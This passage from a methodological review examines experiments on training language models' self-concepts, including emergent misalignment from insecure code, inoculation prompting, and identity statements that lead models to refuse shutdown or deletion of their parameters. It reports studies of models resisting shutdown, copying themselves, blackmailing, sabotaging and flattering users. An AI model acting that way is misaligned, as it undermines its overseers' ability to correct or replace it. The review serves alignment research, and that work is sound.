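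This is fairly good evidence that the models learned more than phrasing, but the tests compared incapable models with capable ones and had no neutral arm, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from each. Several others of the 17 behavioral measures, such as stated confidence, changed with whether the learned belief was positive or negative, whichever belief it was. The only other prediction that held in every set was that worthless models would be less likely than worthy ones to state a need of their own. These tests used the models trained on their own replies, so nobody knows yet whether a model trained on Sam's feelings of incompetence would also stop answering questions it can answer.

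### Insecure code for a class

An earlier matched control changed the reason for a behavior instead of whose behavior it was. In their 2025 work on emergent misalignment, later published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues compared a dataset of insecure code with two controls. One kept the users' requests and replaced the replies with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but had users ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions after training on the original data, and neither control produced broad misalignment.

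The teaching control is the important one because the model learns to write the same code in both cases. If the code itself caused the misalignment, the request should have made no difference.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 and added a test. They asked the same questions without and then with a note saying the user was preparing class materials, which made the questions look more like the teaching data. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers in two runs of the experiment.

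| Training data | Plain questions | Questions framed as class materials |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, first run | 57.7% | 64.1% |
| Same code for teaching, first run | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Insecure code, second run | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| Same code for teaching, second run | 0.6% | 7.3% |

The teaching arm had some misalignment that appeared when the questions resembled the training prompts, as the similarity explanation predicts. But the gap between the arms hardly changed in the first run, from 57.5 points on plain questions to 56.1 on the framed ones, so distance from the training prompts explains little of it. The match was imperfect because the note contained a promise of an answer without intentional errors, whereas the teaching data contained requests for errors. A closer match might have brought out more misalignment.

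The result also depends on the model and the data. Teaching models made from GPT-4o stayed at 0.3% even with the class framing, and the 8.0% for GPT-4.1 fell to zero when that model trained on code it had written itself. The runs that gave 57.7% and 35.8% both used the original insecure replies, but for somewhat different selections of the tasks. Two arms should therefore share the same examples, and the researcher should train each arm several times.

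Many open models do not show the basic effect reliably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 12 of them on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each, and only two models became misaligned on both seeds. The effect did replicate in GPT-4o, with a 23.1-point increase in deception. A researcher studying framing in a smaller model should first confirm that the model shows an effect for the frame to remove.

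### Inoculation prompting

In 2025, two groups turned the same idea into a training method called inoculation prompting. It keeps the training replies the same but changes the prompts, adding an instruction that asks for or describes an unwanted behavior in those replies. The prompts leave out this instruction when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. With an ordinary system prompt during training, the model learned both habits. When the training prompt mentioned one habit, the model mainly carried over the other. After training with a prompt that said the model always responds in Spanish, it wrote capitalized English in 75% of its replies to a new prompt that asked it to be concise. After training with a prompt that mentioned capitals instead, it wrote uncapitalized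 Spanish in 96%.

Tan and colleagues then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code. GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code, but broad misalignment almost disappeared. They think the teaching control works the same way. Models trained on the teaching data also still write insecure code at about the usual rate, so the request did not stop them from learning the behavior but did limit what else changed.

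Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the method in four settings, including code that cheats on its tests and excessive agreement with users. Instructions unrelated to the bad behavior worked much worse than instructions that requested it. Instructions that brought out the behavior more strongly before training usually protected against it better afterwards. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could calculate one. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a replication with three 6.9-billion-parameter models, in which a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

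Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. In terms of the loss above, changing the context c has made the same reply more probable before training starts. Inoculation therefore breaks the rule about matching the starting loss, and that seems to be why it works. The same could be true of the teaching request, since a model should find insecure code more probable when the user has asked for it. These experiments show that the same replies can have very different effects in different contexts, but not that the context worked by changing what the model inferred about itself.

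Suppose a researcher doing character training marks the self-attributed arm with the system prompt "You are a candid assistant" and then tests the model without it. The prompt may inoculate the model against candor, because it already accounts for the candid replies and so training changes the model's default behavior less. The attribution effect would then look small or negative.

A drop in the measured behavior can also be misleading. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that some inoculation prompts cut agreement with users' wrong answers by up to 55.3 points, but the models corrected the user in under 0.6% of cases. They mostly refused, gave no usable answer or did not commit to one.

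### When the frame changes more than the attribution

The main objection to all these designs is that changing the frame also changes the task. A model trained to complete "Sam thought:" learns to predict a report about a third person, while a model trained to reply to a counselor learns to predict its own turn in a conversation. The test is usually a conversation too, which favors the model trained on its own replies, whatever it has learned about itself.

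A fixed frame can also become a trigger for the trained behavior. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that training with any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so the behavior seems to be gone when the prompt is absent. Dubiński and colleagues found an extreme case in models trained on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters. Without a system prompt, most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so almost every time. They sometimes did so even when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

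If the models had understood the frame as an explanation, an instruction with the opposite meaning should not have brought the persona back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly found that negating the prompt that contained an invented word often still drew out misaligned behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived a suppressed behavior most strongly when they put the network in a state close to its state during training. That evidence is only correlational, but it fits the similarity explanation.

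Triggers can't explain everything. Tan and colleagues used a placebo, which is probably the most useful control for this problem. They took one of their working prompts, replaced its statement that the model's code "often has a subtle error of some sort" with a remark that users often ask for code, and kept almost everything else. The placebo gave no protection against misalignment, even though it was also fixed during training and absent at test time. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that real inoculation prompts did better than placebos, and that some protection remained when the prompt was present during the test.

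Researchers can also vary the frame's wording so that no single phrase becomes the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept the requests, replies and frequencies constant and changed only the system prompts on a small set of clean examples. Giving these examples one neutral prompt instead of the inoculation prompt reduced the average spread of the unwanted trait, and using many different harmless prompts reduced it further.

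When two frames differ in more than one way, the researcher can test the differences separately. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) does this with prompts instead of training. Models held on to a position on a moral dilemma more when the prompt presented it as their own, but that version of the prompt contained both "Note that" and "your". Testing all four combinations showed that "your" caused the effect. The equivalent for character training is to cross attribution with format, which gives four conditions: the model's own reply, Corin's reply, a log of the model's conversation and a log of Corin's. The attribution effect should have the same sign in both formats. The signs differed when Wu and colleagues' own-reply and diary arms were each compared with Sam's thoughts.

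Another experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests how to match the frames even more closely. They first taught a model to answer in capitals when the system prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when it called it Bob. Then they trained it on capitalized Spanish replies under one name or the other. The two frames differed only in the name, and neither name had implied anything about capitals or Spanish before the experiment. Training under either name still limited how much the model picked up the habit it had learned to associate with that name, though the effect was weaker for Alice.

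A researcher could use this to test for a self-model by teaching one copy of a model that Corin is its own name and another copy that Corin is a rival company's assistant, in otherwise identical texts. Both copies would then train on identical material about Corin's candor, down to the tokens and format. If only the copy taught that it is Corin later reported the deleted records, the format of that material could not explain the difference. The weak result for Alice is a reason to check first that the initial lesson worked, by asking each copy who Corin is.

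## Training on identity statements with no behavior in them

The designs so far train a model on some behavior and vary whose behavior it is. A researcher can also leave out the behavior and train the model only on statements about what the model is. If the model then acts differently, it can't have copied the new behavior from demonstrations, because the training data contained none. It may still have followed a hint in the statements or picked up their tone, so the test is more convincing when the statements contain little besides the identity.

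### Early experiments with described behavior

In an early experiment of this kind, *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as the German-speaking Pangolin, and then prompted it to answer as each of them. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the model did the chatbot's task in 17% of tests, compared with about 2% before training. With 300 copies of a single sentence per chatbot, it never got above 6%, and Berglund and colleagues think even that was noise in the scoring. Anyone writing identity statements should therefore write each one in many ways.

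None of this required the model to represent itself as Pangolin. The missing part was what Berglund and colleagues call self-locating knowledge. In their example, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

*Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested statements that conflicted with demonstrations. Meinke and Evans trained Llama-2 7B Chat to refuse medical questions about body parts and to answer questions about broken objects. They also trained it on statements that it should answer questions about certain body parts that did not appear in the demonstrations. The statements raised the log-odds of answering by 0.58 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.94), which would raise a 1% chance of answering to 1.8%. Meinke and Evans give 3%.

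A second task was about whether teachers in various countries are male or female. The effect shrank but mostly remained when the statements avoided the words "male" and "female" or named only cities, so the models were not just matching words. The effect also grew surprisingly little between the smallest GPT-3 model and the largest, which has over 400 times as many parameters.

Later work instead trained models on behavior and examined how they described it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts one result in which models trained on insecure code could report that the code they write is insecure. Chua and colleagues (2026) went back to training on statements, using claims by the model to be conscious. The models developed new preferences about shutdown, memory and monitoring, but a claim to be conscious already suggests that the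 speaker has something to lose.

### Five meanings of "I"

For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho tried to write identity statements that don't suggest any behavior. They varied only what "I" refers to, which they call its referent. Each of their five definitions of "I" specifies the referent, what else counts as the same self, which changes the self survives, and when it ends.

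A model with the weights identity is one set of parameters, and it ends when no copy of them exists. A model with the instance identity is one running process, and it ends with that process even if someone replays the conversation elsewhere. A model with the family identity is a series of related models. A model with the goal or preference identity is whatever objective or preferences it has, and it lasts as long as any system shares them.

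Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions, 25 on each part of the definition. Anthropic's Opus 5 paraphrased each question 11 times, bringing the total to 1,200, and Opus 4.6 answered them according to each definition. Opus 5 then reviewed every question and answer to screen out anything that stated or implied a preference, desire, intention or action, made a value judgment, or claimed consciousness. Finally, each of five open models wrote its own reasoning to go with the answers, so that training would disturb its usual reasoning as little as possible. Training produced 25 models, one for each pairing of open model and identity.

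"I end when those parameters no longer exist" passes this filter, but "I don't want anyone to delete my parameters" fails. The earlier identity statement, "I would sooner admit an error than defend it", also fails because it expresses a preference. Almost any statement of a character trait would fail, since calling an assistant candid describes how it behaves.

That makes the method much better for studying what a model represents itself to be than for studying character. It could still serve as the first step of the experiment that teaches a model its name is Corin and then trains it on material about Corin's candor.

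### What a filter can miss

The review covered the questions and answers, but Hao and Ho do not mention reviewing the reasoning that the open models added. A model explaining why it ends when its parameters disappear could easily add that it doesn't want them to disappear. Someone repeating the experiment should filter the reasoning too, or at least search it for words such as "want", "protect" and "loss".

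Some of the permitted words also imply that something is good or bad. People usually write about the end of a person as something bad, and language models are trained on a great deal of such writing. A definition saying that copies "stop counting as the same system" might give the same information with less of that association. Training a second arm on this more neutral wording would show how much of the effect depends on the word "end".

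A careful reader can also miss what a model will learn from a dataset. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to build 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data but produce one of eight unexpected behaviors, including resistance to shutdown. They showed machine learning researchers some of the datasets and asked them to predict a behavior. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a frontier language model in 86%, where guessing would give 50%.

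Ye and colleagues were searching for data that would fool readers, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary filter fails. But they suggest an easy extra check. Opus 5 looked for forbidden content in each example, but a reviewer could also read a large sample and predict which behaviors training on it will change. If the reviewer predicts resistance to deletion, the researcher should find out which sentences led to that prediction.

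### Refusals to end the model's own referent

In the main test, an operator proposes a change that would end one thing, such as the model's parameters or its running process. The operator says either option meets the team's requirements and asks the model to approve or decline. Hao and Ho took 64 samples from each model in each scenario and swapped the order of the options in half of them.

They report that refusals to end the model's own referent rose by 45 points for the weights identity, 52 for the instance identity, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preference, an average of 31. They describe these as changes from the untrained models, but their results for the individual models do not support this. The table gives the average refusal rates over the five models.

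| Identity | What the proposal would end | Untrained models | Models with this identity | Models with the other four identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Current parameters | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Instance | Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Family | Model series | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | Current objective | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preference | Current preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Compared with the untrained models, the changes are +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points. Compared with the models trained on the other four identities, the differences are +47, +55, +24, +8 and +24 points, which are close to the published figures. So the published figures seem to measure the gap between identities rather than the change from before training.

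The average of 31 survives this correction, because it doesn't depend on the untrained models. Let Rᵢⱼ be the rate at which models with identity i refuse to end referent j. Averaging the earlier specificity measure over the five identities gives

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(R_{ii} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j\neq i}R_{ij}\right) = 75.0 - 43.7 = 31.3.$$

The untrained rate for each referent cancels out of the calculation, which subtracts it once and adds back a quarter of it four times. The trained models refused to end their own referent 75% of the time and to end something else 44% of the time. The untrained models refused the same proposals 57% of the time on average. Training therefore raised refusals by 18 points when the proposal was to end the model's own referent and lowered them by 14 points otherwise.

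Refusals fell in 14 of the 20 combinations in which the proposal would end something other than the model's referent, which is good evidence against a general increase in self-protection. Models with the family identity refused to give up their current parameters 5% of the time, down from 53% before training. This fits the definition of that identity, in which the series survives a change to any one member.

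Two of the baselines are poor. The untrained models already refused 97% of proposals to replace their preferences, so training could hardly raise that rate. Untrained gpt-oss-120b usually declined to discuss its own deployment. It reached a decision in only 9 of 64 samples about its goal, and its refusal rate is calculated from those 9. Without gpt-oss-120b, the refusal rate for the goal identity rises by 15.5 points instead of staying the same.

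### Copies and a self that cannot be copied

Hao and Ho also told each model about another deployment with the same parameters, memories, goal and preferences, and asked whether the two were the same individual. In a substitution scenario, the operator would shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to either an identical or an unrelated deployment. In a replication scenario, the operator would make an extra copy of either the model or an unrelated system, with no practical benefit. The table shows how often the models answered that they and the identical deployment were the same individual, and how often they approved each proposal.

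| Identity | "That is me" | Identical substitute | Unrelated substitute | Copy of itself | Copy of unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | <1% | 47% | 58% | 15% | 0% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% | 19% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% | 16% |
| Preference | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% | 25% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% | 13% |

The instance identity is the negative control, because its definition rules out any copy being the same self. In the substitution scenario, instance models rejected both substitutes nearly every time, as expected, while the other four identities made models much more willing to accept an identical substitute than an unrelated one. Neither a liking for copies nor a dislike of shutdown could produce both results. The weights models usually refused to let an operator delete their parameters but usually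 agreed when the same parameters would continue elsewhere.

The control works less well for replication. Hao and Ho conclude that the instance identity never produces self-replicating behavior, but in four of the five models it raised approval of proposals to copy the model from an average of 1.5% to 29%. The other four identities raised approval to between 49% and 64% in the same models, so roughly half of that increase did not require a self that can be copied. The averages across all five models obscure this because Gemma-4-31B-it approved 69% of such proposals before training and at most 12% afterwards with any of the five identities.

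### From the definition to the refusal

The training text states that the model ends when its parameters are gone. The test is whether the model approves a proposal to delete them. The training text contains no refusal, but refusal follows from it with one added premise, that one should not agree to one's own end, and pretraining supplies plenty of examples of that.

Other outcomes are even closer to the training data. A quarter of the training questions were about what counts as the same self, so asking a model whether an identical deployment is itself mostly tests whether it learned that definition. The substitution results then follow from combining the definition with when that self ends. Models did combine the two and act on the result in their choices, which is informative. But they could have done this by applying a rule from the training text, without any wider change in how they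 represent themselves.

In another scenario, the results may have depended heavily on how close an option's wording was to the definition of the identity. Hao and Ho asked models which three features of their current setup to carry over to a second deployment. Models with the family identity chose "the archive of earlier checkpoints" only 5% of the time. When the option became "the current model series", with its planned successors, they chose it 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the untrained models. Hao and Ho point out that the first option was a weak test because the series would continue without its archive, but the second option is also closer to the words of the definition.

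All the outcomes are choices from a short list in hypothetical situations where the prompt draws attention to the relevant feature. An outcome further from the data might be an agent's behavior during a routine job. For example, a model with the weights identity could be freeing disk space when it finds a file containing its own parameters. The task wouldn't mention identity, so the model would have to recognize that the definition applied.

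Hao and Ho trained each version with a single random seed. The 64 samples show fairly precisely what one trained model does, but another training run on the same data could produce a model that behaves differently. Using five base models helps, though it can't separate differences between models from chance differences between runs. Training two of the models with three seeds each would have been useful.

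### Voice, directives and refusal policies

A statement about a model's identity also has a voice and may contain instructions. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked ten models to describe themselves and put the descriptions in the prompts of fresh copies and of other models. They compared the models' choices on 110 preference questions. A score of 1 meant identical choices, and a model tested twice without a description scored 0.979.

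Putting a model's own 500-word self-description in the prompt changed its choices, lowering the average score to 0.918. If the description had simply reminded the model of what it is, its choices should have stayed about the same. Another model's description lowered the score almost as much, to 0.926, while a text about ocean currents lowered it only to 0.954. Each model also responded to self-descriptions in a characteristic way. The changes that different authors' descriptions caused in one model had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, but only 0.29 with the changes that unrelated prose caused. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from reading this kind of text, whichever model it describes.

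Babu and colleagues say that their controls do not separate the meaning of a self-description from its first-person voice, its directives or its refusal policies. For example, one of Gemma 4 31B's descriptions included an instruction to say that it has no preferences. After reading it, Gemma answered too few of the questions for the result to count. An experimenter could easily mistake the effect of such an instruction for the effect of an identity.

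Descriptions may also work because of the directives in them. Babu and colleagues gave some models explicit policies, such as preferring caution and human oversight, and asked them to describe themselves while following the policy. These descriptions moved other models 0.185 closer to the choices of the model that wrote them, compared with 0.198 for the policy itself. Ordinary self-descriptions produced no gain on the same questions. The descriptions written under a policy may just have repeated its instructions, and Hao and Ho's filter is meant to remove that kind of content.

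Babu and colleagues used prompts rather than fine-tuning, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to fine-tuned models. The same confounds can still arise, because training examples may contain the features that caused them in the prompts. In Hao and Ho's experiment, the answers for all five identities came from the same model under the same rules, so a first-person voice can't easily explain the differences between identities. Refusal policies are harder to rule out. On the proposal to replace its parameters, gpt-oss-120b reached a decision in 53% of samples with the instance identity and in at least 90% with the goal identity. A researcher should report how often the model declines to answer in each arm, along with what it chooses.

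### The missing neutral and other-system arms

Hao and Ho's appendices contain a sixth identity, which includes the model's tools as well as its weights, but no neutral arm. A neutral arm could train gpt-oss-120b on the same 1,200 questions with answers that don't commit to a definition ("People count copies of a program in different ways"). It would give a much better baseline for the 18-point rise and the 14-point fall, because training on any answers to these questions might teach the model to discuss its deployment.

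More importantly, they have no arm that applies the definitions to another system. A researcher could train a model on the sentence "Corin is its weight file, and Corin ends when no copy of that file exists", and then propose deleting the model's own parameters. If the model refused as often as one trained on statements about itself, it would have learned a general view of what AI systems are and applied it to itself.

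One of the existing scenarios suggests that the models apply some of this to other systems too. Hao and Ho asked three of the models to configure a successor, first for themselves and then for an unrelated deployment. Models with the family, goal and preference identities kept the existing series, goal or preferences 95% of the time for their own successor and 87% of the time for the other system's. The untrained models, which answered only about preferences, kept them 96% of the time for their own successor and 95% for the other system's. A tendency to preserve whatever a system already has can therefore look like self-preservation when a model is asked only about itself.

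## Comparing reasons and character descriptions with plain demonstrations

Developers usually don't train an assistant on identity statements alone. They keep the demonstrations and add something to them, such as the assistant's reason for acting or a description of the kind of assistant it is. If the model then behaves better in new situations, that doesn't by itself show that it learned a character rather than just a set of replies, because the added reasons are not the only difference in the data. Replies that contain reasons are also longer, often come from a different prompt or author, and may show better behavior.

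### What to hold constant

Suppose the plain demonstration is "You're right, I counted March twice. The correct total is 4,310." The version with a reason adds a sentence in the middle: "You'll be planning around this figure, so getting it right matters more than looking careful." To measure that sentence's effect, the researcher should give both arms the same number of examples and tokens, use the same model to write the text, and keep the assistant's final action the same.

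Equal examples and equal tokens conflict, because reasons take up space. With 1,000 examples in each arm, the arm with reasons has more text. If the researcher drops examples until the token counts match, that arm covers fewer situations. Length also changes how much the model learns from the action itself. When the loss is an average over the tokens of a reply, an action of *a* tokens in a reply with *r* other tokens gets a weight of

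$$\frac{a}{a+r}.$$

If the action takes 20 tokens and the reason takes 60, the weight on the action falls from 1 to 1/4.

Filler solves both problems. In a third arm, the middle sentence has the same length and position but gives no reason ("The budget covers twelve months and lists March between February and April"). The effect of the reasons is then

$$Y(\text{demonstrations} + \text{reasons}) - Y(\text{demonstrations} + \text{filler}).$$

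The same model should write the reasons and the filler, and the researcher should paste each into an otherwise unchanged reply. If a model rewrites the whole reply instead, someone has to check that the assistant still does the same thing at the end of the reply.

### Refusals with ethical reasoning

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report the best-known result in favor of reasons in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of similar scenarios in which the assistant never gave in to the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

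Next they generated replies with added instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to object openly to unjust rules. They removed these instructions before training. The new replies contained more reasoning about ethics. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

The amount of data does not seem to explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, though they did not match the number of tokens.

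The final action was less well matched between the two datasets. In one example of the improved replies, the assistant refuses to falsify performance data and plans to make its objections clear and seek proper channels. In the plain example, it refuses to sabotage a rival system and carries on. The improved data therefore also demonstrated what to do instead of misbehaving. The assistant in the plain example does give a reason, that sabotage would compromise its integrity, so both datasets contain some reasoning but in different amounts.

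The improved replies may also have given the model more to learn. Without the extra instructions that had produced them, they were probably harder for Sonnet 4 to predict than the plain replies. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues report that training on highly aligned replies lowers misalignment more when a prompt calling for ruthlessness precedes them. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, because the prompt makes good behavior harder to predict. Measuring the loss on each dataset before training would show how much the two sets of replies differed in predictability.

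Kutasov and colleagues got their most efficient result from 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to relax a rule that requires human approval for large defensive measures. This dataset did as well as the 85 million tokens of refusals.

Here the smaller dataset did just as well, so its size can't explain the result. But the topics, the format and how the replies were produced all changed at once. The most informative comparison is within the advice data. In the last step of the pipeline, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than before training. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, gave a rate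 of 2%, within the margin of error.

So the quality of the replies mattered a lot, but the drafts came from a prompt that encouraged Claude to follow its constitution, and they presumably gave reasons too. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, the advice, or both. To separate these effects, a researcher could have Claude rewrite only the reasons and leave the advice unchanged.

### Why better reasoning is not yet a self-model

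Even a perfectly matched experiment would leave several possible explanations for why training on reasons works. The model may have learned to write out ethical considerations before it acts, which is itself a behavior. After the advice training, Sonnet 4 responded to one blackmail scenario by listing five options, arguing against blackmail and then accepting its shutdown. If misalignment returned when the model had to act without writing anything first, the training would have worked mainly through this habit.

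The model may also have learned ethical norms that apply to everyone. Using someone's affair as leverage is wrong no matter who does it, and the advice data are mostly about what users should do. A model could apply such norms to its own conduct even if its self-model hadn't changed.

The improved refusals also contain identity statements. In the example about performance data, the assistant says that it is "explicitly opposed to deception", repeating an instruction that described the model. Sentences like this could have changed the self-model, with the ethical arguments adding little. Two more arms would help test this. One would keep the arguments, such as "Changing these figures would mislead the people who rely on them", but remove the self-descriptions. The other would attribute the same replies to Corin.

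### A stated policy and an irrelevant sentence

A much simpler experiment shows how misleading a comparison without filler can be. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 150 elementary math problems with worked solutions. Each solution ended with the answer in a box, a standard format for math answers. They then asked the model for things like gift ideas and technical help and counted how often it boxed those answers too.

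In some arms they put one fixed sentence before every solution and left the rest of the reply identical to the last character.

| Sentence before each solution | Boxed answers outside math |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in `\boxed{}`." | 94.5% |
| The same sentence, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
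| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other fillers | 21.5% to 24.7% |

A researcher who ran only the first two arms would attribute 84.2 percentage points to the stated policy. The policy's content adds 32.0 points over the strongest filler and 73.0 over the weakest, so between 13% and 62% of the apparent effect comes from having a sentence there at all.

De la Fuente and Conmy say they can't explain why irrelevant sentences help, but they suspect that mentioning "problems" encourages the model to treat a request as a problem with a formatted answer. The first-person voice is not the reason, because the sentence about effort begins with the same four words as the policy and still did worse than the impersonal sentence about a set of problems.

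Under the similarity explanation, the filler sentence itself might cause boxes to appear outside math. If the model learns to open every reply with the same sentence, a reply about gifts begins just like the math replies, and the network's state may be close to the one in which it learned to use a box. A researcher could check whether the filler models write their filler sentence outside math, and whether the boxes appear mainly in replies that contain it.

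Every arm that adds a statement to demonstrations therefore needs a matching arm that adds a filler statement instead, and preferably several, because results here differed by up to 41 points between fillers. For the candid assistant, the filler for "I am a candid assistant" could be "I am a software assistant", used in the same position and the same number of times.

The arm with no loss on the boxed answer shows how the policy probably worked. The training text still contained the boxes, but the model was not directly trained to produce them. Training it to produce the sentence was enough to get boxed answers. De la Fuente and Conmy think the model writes the sentence and then stays consistent with it. Starting the model's reply with the sentence at test time also makes a boxed answer more likely.

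Following a sentence that is already in the reply is ordinary instruction following, and it doesn't require a lasting view of what the model is, even though the sentence begins with "I always". In another arm, paraphrases of the policy appeared anywhere from the first to the fifth sentence, and the boxing rate was still 95.6%, although this arm used a different model and more examples. The policy therefore doesn't have to open the reply, but the model could still have written it somewhere before the answer. A stricter test would prevent the model from writing it at all. Similarly, if the candid assistant reports the deleted records only after writing that it is candid, the training has taught it to write a sentence that it then follows, and a developer should worry about situations where the model acts without writing anything.

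### Removing one kind of reason

De la Fuente and Conmy also trained Qwen3.5-4B on two more character-like traits, concern for animals and self-preservation. For each trait, GPT-4.1 wrote a reply and then rewrote it to make the reasons more explicit. A third, "stripped" version kept the recommendation but replaced the reasons.

The name is slightly misleading because the stripped replies still contain reasons. When a user asks whether to kill a harmless spider, the rewritten reply recommends moving it outdoors because it may be able to suffer. The stripped reply also recommends moving it, but because that avoids a mess and spiders eat pests. This is a good control for testing whether any reason would work as well, since the action stays the same and the level of detail roughly the same, but it can't show what would happen with no reasons.

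Models trained on the original or rewritten replies expressed more concern for animals in 200 new prompts than those trained on the stripped replies. But the judge scored expressed concern, which the rewritten replies are full of. The supposed reasons were therefore examples of the behavior being measured, so the arm with reasons had more demonstrations of it. Counting recommendations to spare the animal would have been a fairer test of whether the reasons changed anything beyond the wording.

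The self-preservation experiment has a different problem, which is that the author changed along with the content. GPT-4.1 wrote the rewritten replies and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the stripped ones. When a user asks whether the model wants to keep answering questions, the model says in the rewritten reply that it does and that it strongly values continuity. The stripped reply says that "maintaining the ability to answer questions in the future is useful" and mentions much the same losses. This comparison comes close to testing whether a first-person stake matters, so it is the more interesting comparison for studying self-models. The rewritten replies produced the strongest self-preservation in 36 test conversations about shutdown and replacement.

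### Who wrote the training data

De la Fuente and Conmy's results show that it matters which model writes the training text. They had either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B, the model in training, rewrite the same GPT-4.1 replies. Qwen's rewrites are on-model data, meaning text written by the model in training, and GPT-4.1's are off-model data. The researchers then measured each trait and the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

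After training on Qwen's rewrites, GPQA accuracy was 67% for the animal trait and 69% for self-preservation, compared with about 73% before training. With rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, it fell to between 57% and 60%. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered accuracy about as little as the student's own, so the larger drop probably came from training on text unlike the student's, not from the author being a stronger model. The GPT-4.1 rewrites also produced stronger traits, but GPT-4.1 may have stated the reasons more explicitly. If so, some of the apparent effect of the author came from the content of the rewrites.

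The choice of model that writes the training replies can make a large difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, one training set consists of Claude Opus replies that apply a philosophy of impermanence. De la Fuente and Conmy trained one copy of Qwen3-32B on these replies and another on replies that Qwen wrote from the same specification. They then measured how often each model chose murder or copying itself out in test scenarios, which the original model did at least 40% of the time. The rate was 2% to 3% with the Opus replies and 12% with Qwen's. If a researcher compared reasons written by Opus with plain demonstrations written by Qwen, a gap of this size could appear even if the reasons had no effect.

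Lost capability can distort the results too. One version of Qwen3-32B trained on the Opus replies gave a final answer to about 71% of the GPQA questions, down from about 98%. A model that often fails to finish may look safer in a test that counts harmful actions, so a researcher should report unfinished answers separately.

When off-model data is unavoidable, the researcher can add some of the model's own text to every arm. De la Fuente and Conmy mixed 2,956 of Qwen's replies to ordinary instructions with 9,963 of the Opus examples. GPQA accuracy recovered from 48% to 69%, and the rate of harmful choices stayed at 4%. Claude Sonnet's replies to the same instructions did not restore accuracy. Adding Qwen's replies only after the other training restored accuracy but eroded the trait.

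### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

A model can be trained on character descriptions written as documents about the assistant or as the assistant's own answers. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats using nearly the same content. For each document about Claude's constitution, they had Claude write a user question that the document, lightly rephrased, would answer. The chat version therefore consisted of statements about Claude's identity.

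Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mostly from documents in pretraining, and that chat training on unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant invents answers on this topic. This is one of their better-matched comparisons, but it mainly measures what the model knows about Claude.

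After the document training, the models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap remained when the later chat training included good replies in line with the constitution, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model had not fully attached to the Claude persona. Like GPT-3 in the Pangolin experiment, it may have lacked self-locating knowledge, meaning that it knew about Claude but not that it was Claude. The wording could also be partly responsible, because asking what "you" think may prompt stock answers about not having opinions.

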